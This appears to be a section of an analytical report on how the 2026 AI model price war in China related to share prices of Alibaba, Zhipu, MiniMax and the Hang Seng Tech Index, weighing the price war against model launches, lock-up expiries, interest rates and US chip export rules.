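ByteDance is not publicly listed, so investors' reaction to the price war shows only in its competitors' shares. Alibaba rose 7% on 3 August 2026, the day it launched Qwen3.8-Max. Zhipu and MiniMax fell sharply later that month, just after DeepSeek announced higher prices. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, lost 26% between 14 August and 4 December. Falling model prices explain little of that decline. Weak company results, US limits on chips and high interest rates fit the timing better.

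ByteDance is privately held, and its valuation changes when investors trade a block of its shares or the company buys shares back from staff. These deals are usually too infrequent to show how investors reacted to a particular week's news. Among listed companies, Alibaba and Tencent resemble ByteDance most, because they also have large older businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax earn their money mainly from AI models, so their shares react far more strongly to news about AI models.

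### Before August

Shares in the big internet companies had already fallen sharply by the summer. The Business Times' *China misses out on AI boom* (2026) reported on 30 June that the MSCI China Index, a broad measure of Chinese shares, was down 15%, and that only Indonesia's market had done worse. Tencent and Alibaba had dropped by more than 29%, losing $337 billion of market value. These losses appear to run from the start of the year. If so, they cover the spring, when both companies were raising their AI prices, as well as the price cuts of late May and June.

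Zhipu's shares listed in January at HK$116.20 and peaked at HK$2,980, almost 26 times as much. MiniMax's peaked at HK$1,330 in March. Both stocks were extremely volatile. Zhipu closed more than 32% higher on 15 June, according to a headline linked from 马's *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* (2026). Headlines linked from 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026) show Zhipu down more than 15% during trading on 23 June and up nearly 30% on 21 July.

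On the mainland, the STAR 50, an index of technology and chip companies listed in Shanghai, lost more than 10% in the first half of July. In *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters*, Zhang (2026) linked the drop to a very large new listing and to worries about US interest rates. A big listing can pull down other shares because investors sell them to buy the new ones.

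### From August to December

Gulf Times reported that Alibaba's shares rose 7% during trading on 3 August but gave no closing price. Technology shares as a whole seem to have risen in the following days. By 14 August, brokers quoted by 金融界 were discussing a strong rally. CSC Financial called it a rebound from very low prices, not the start of a lasting rise.

The table shows closing moves on five later dates. The August figures come from 金融界 and 钛媒体's *港股收评：恒生科技指数跌0.9%* (2026). The 25 November figures come from 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* and Faisal's *China's AI Bubble Has Burst* (2026). The December figures come from 马, 金融界 and 格隆汇's *港股收评：连跌4日！* (2026).

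| Date (2026) | Hang Seng Tech Index | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 4,707.62 (−1.77%) | Down over 12% | Down over 3% |
| 18 August | −0.9% | Down over 4% | Down over 13% |
| 25 November | −2.6% | HK$87.40 (−13.8%) | −15.1% |
| 3 December | 3,517.81 (−0.64%) | Up over 19% | Up over 3% |
| 4 December | 3,469.14 (−1.38%) | Up over 17% | Up over 2% |

At midday on 18 August, Zhipu was down 16.6%, after touching HK$1,000, and MiniMax was down 12.2%. MiniMax had recovered most of its loss by the close. 第一财经 dates the fall to the 19th, but its article appeared at 2.30pm on the 18th, so that must be a mistake.

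By 18 August, Zhipu had fallen more than 60% from its peak and MiniMax had fallen 78%, to HK$293. MiniMax closed at HK$87.40 on 25 November, its lowest close since listing, 93% below its March peak and 70% below its 18 August price. It gained about 40% over 3 and 4 December, but even double the November low would have been 87% below the peak.

Alibaba fell 2.84% and Tencent 2.17% on 4 December, according to 金融界. The Hong Kong market fell for the fourth day in a row.

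### Did the price war drive the falls?

The dates mostly suggest that the price war did not cause the fall in Chinese technology shares, although Semafor's report of early August implied that it did by mentioning the fall directly after the price war.

Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell after DeepSeek announced a price increase, which suggests that cheap models were not their main problem. The increase should otherwise have helped them by making their own prices look lower in comparison. MiniMax fell more than 12% on 14 August, the day after DeepSeek published its new prices, and Zhipu fell more than 13% on 18 August, the day after they took effect. Zhipu's 32% gain came in mid-June, when companies were announcing one price cut after another.

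On 13 August, DeepSeek also released a better version of V4-Pro, which outscored Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and MiniMax's M3 on Artificial Analysis' index. Investors may have sold Zhipu and MiniMax shares because of the new model, despite its higher price.

Alibaba's rise on 3 August also counts against the claim. Qwen3.8-Max cost much less than the strongest American models, and investors evidently cared more about its quality than about the profit Alibaba gave up. MiniMax's jump in December looks similar at first. On 3 December it released a new flagship, M4, at a price that 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) called highly competitive. The programming job in the earlier example would cost $3.65 on M4, compared with $9.50 on Qwen3.8-Max.

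M4 cost 20 yuan per million output tokens, while Tencent's CloudBase had been selling M3 for 8.4 yuan, so it was not a price cut for MiniMax's own customers. 证券时报 attributes the share gains on 3 and 4 December to M4. But MiniMax released the model on the evening of 3 December, after trading had ended, so M4 can explain that day's 19% rise only if investors expected the launch. On 4 December the shares were up by more than 45% at one point, then lost most of that gain.

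Some evidence does support the price-war explanation:

- MiniMax's shares began to fall quickly after it launched M3 on 1 June, and it halved M3's price that month.
- Zhipu's drop on 23 June came on the day Alibaba announced its 80% night-time discount on Qwen3.7-Max. ByteDance launched Doubao 2.1 Pro on the same day, so a strong new rival is an equally good explanation.
- On 16 November, when Tencent released Hy4 flash at a 95% lower price, MiniMax was down more than 13% and Zhipu more than 10% by 9.50am. Tencent may not yet have released the model at that hour.

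Price competition can also lower share prices gradually. 第一财经 points out that Zhipu had been able to raise its prices several times because its models were ahead, but that further increases had become harder as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered cheaper models. Investors who expect lower model prices in future years will pay less for a share today, even if model prices rise that week. This plausibly explains part of the long decline in Zhipu and MiniMax shares, but not what happened on 14 and 18 August.

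### Other explanations for August

第一财经 puts most weight on the number of new models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and xAI's Grok 4.6, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B followed in the second week of August. A company whose lead lasts only weeks has little time to profit from it. Zhipu's launch also disappointed investors, who had hoped for a larger flagship rather than another model of the same size. Goldman Sachs called GLM-5.3 another major leap for Chinese AI but kept a neutral rating on the shares.

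This explanation fits the week of the fall well, but it fits the exact day less well. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August, and its shares had their largest fall on the following Tuesday.

The prospect of new listings also weighed on Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares, though more slowly. When the two companies went public in January, investors who wanted shares in a Chinese model developer had almost no other choice in Hong Kong, so they paid a premium. By August, Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to list there, and OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to list in the US, so investors could expect to spread their money among several developers.

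More of MiniMax's own shares also became available to trade. Early shareholders usually can't sell for some months after a listing, a restriction called a lock-up. 证券时报 lists the end of the lock-up on a large block of shares among the reasons for MiniMax's decline, along with larger losses, fiercer competition and a shortage of computing power. Mainland investors bought a net HK$596 million of MiniMax shares over three trading days to 18 November, yet the price fell 20.5%. Other investors were selling heavily, and they may well have included early shareholders, though the trading data don't identify the sellers.

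Some investors also didn't want to buy more Zhipu shares before its half-year results because profits might swing widely, 第一财经 reported. That would reduce buying throughout August and make the price more sensitive to bad news, but it doesn't explain a fall on any particular day.

The index's 1.77% fall on 14 August has a separate explanation. Shares in the online retailer JD.com fell 10.41% that day, around the time of its half-year results, which showed revenue growth of only 0.66%. If JD.com made up 5% of the index, its fall alone would have taken off about half a percentage point, or nearly a third of the total drop. Meituan, the food-delivery company, fell 4.44%. Alibaba fell 1.64% and Tencent 0.23%, so the two companies with the largest AI cloud businesses fell less than the index.

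Investors were selling both model developers and chip makers on 18 August. The chip manufacturer Hua Hong fell nearly 8%, and the chip designers Montage and GigaDevice each fell more than 6%. These falls contradict another theory, that investors were moving money out of model developers and into chip makers, which profit from AI use whatever a token costs.

### The larger fall in the autumn

The Hang Seng Tech Index was down 38% for the year in late November, its worst year on record, according to Faisal. If it was still down by roughly that much on 4 December, it had been down only about 16% for the year on 14 August, so more than half of the year's loss came after DeepSeek had raised its prices. Cheap models were still available, as OpenAI cut prices again in September and Tencent in November, but other causes of the index's fall had grown much stronger.

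The sell-off spread far beyond companies that sell models. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) reported that mainland shares had lost about that amount between May and late October, and that the CSI 300, an index of the 300 largest mainland companies, entered a bear market on 22 October. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI companies made up 42% of the value of Chinese shares, so a loss of confidence in AI could pull down the whole market. By 23 November the STAR 50 index had fallen about 44% from its summer peak, compared with about 18% for the Nasdaq, according to IANS's *China's AI ambitions face fresh test as tech selloff dents investor confidence* (2026). Many STAR 50 companies make chips or equipment and would normally benefit if cheap tokens led people to use more AI.

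Interest rates were part of the cause. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was close to 5% in late October, and oil cost more than $111 a barrel. Higher rates reduce the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. A profit of HK$100 in ten years is worth about HK$61 today at a rate of 5%, but HK$56 at 6%. Zhipu and MiniMax were still making losses, so nearly all of their value depended on distant profits.

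In their November results, companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index missed analysts' revenue forecasts by 1.1%, the widest miss in two years. After Tencent reported, two state banks overtook it to become China's most valuable listed companies. The video company Kuaishou stopped giving forecasts and disclosing its AI revenue.

New US export rules that took effect on 19 November required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese developers had been renting computing power. Julia Pan, an analyst at the brokerage UOB Kay Hian, expected technology shares to stagnate as long as Chinese companies lacked access to chips. Limited access to chips may help explain the enthusiasm for M4, which MiniMax had adapted to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba.

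Doubts about American AI companies also affected Hong Kong shares. On 4 December, shares in makers of memory chips, circuit boards and optical parts fell steeply. Gelonghui (格隆汇) linked the fall to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion since September, which one source said was 20% below the company's target.

### Can a sector lead in AI and still be a poor investment?

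Semafor quoted an unnamed expert's view that an industry with world-leading technology can still be "a poor place in which to seek market gains". Readers can't tell whether the expert was an investor, an economist or a commentator, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it.

A company can make a good product without keeping much of the profit from it. When several companies make similar advances, competition passes much of the benefit to customers through lower prices. Rob Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, made this case on 4 August in Bloomberg's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* (2026), describing Chinese AI companies as "trapped in a brutal price war, prioritizing market share over profitability". Open weights add to this pressure on prices.

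Lea called ByteDance the most extreme example and cited "a 99% discount to prevailing market rates". The figure matches the discount ByteDance claimed for Doubao Pro in 2024. It doesn't apply to Seedance, which Bloomberg discusses in the same passage, because ByteDance priced Seedance well above its Chinese rivals.

High share prices are a second difficulty, because they may already reflect the success investors expect. At the summer peak, STAR 50 companies traded at about 250 times their annual earnings on average. The multiple was still around 100 in late November, against roughly 30 for the Nasdaq 100. If share prices stayed the same, earnings would have to more than triple to bring the multiple down to 30. Jian Shi Cortesi, a fund manager at GAM Investments, thought Chinese AI shares would have to fall by another 30% to 50% to become attractive.

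Returns on Zhipu's shares depended heavily on the purchase price. At the low of HK$1,000 on 18 August, investors who had bought at the listing price in January still had 8.6 times their money, while those who had bought at the peak had lost two-thirds. Alibaba's gain on 3 August also shows that shareholders can profit from a technical advance, at least for a day.

However, the optimists' forecasts in 2026 were poor. In July, Zhang argued that the fall in AI shares would be short because AI companies' earnings were strong and foreign investors wanted to hold more Chinese assets. By late October, the STAR 50 was 40% below its peak.

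By December, optimists relied more on low share valuations than on AI. Kinger Lau, Goldman Sachs' chief China equity strategist, expected Hong Kong shares to start 2027 weakly and recover later, with room for the Hang Seng Index to rise about 20%. He noted that when the MSCI China Index had traded at ten times expected earnings or less, it had risen over the next 12 months more than 80% of the time. That record covers the whole market, including banks, so it offers little guidance on Zhipu or MiniMax.

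CITIC Securities saw a chance of a rebound lasting some months, because many investors had bet on further falls by selling borrowed shares that they would have to buy back. China Merchants Securities also thought the recovery could continue for a while but warned against rushing to buy, since the internet companies had yet to show that their AI spending would produce profit and cash.

CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) cites analysts who thought the downturn did not necessarily threaten China's AI ambitions. But poor returns can eventually weaken capability too. Moonshot and MiniMax need investors' money to buy computing power, and when share prices are low they must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. ByteDance can pay for chips from its profits and bank loans, so a weak stock market could strengthen its position against rival start-ups.
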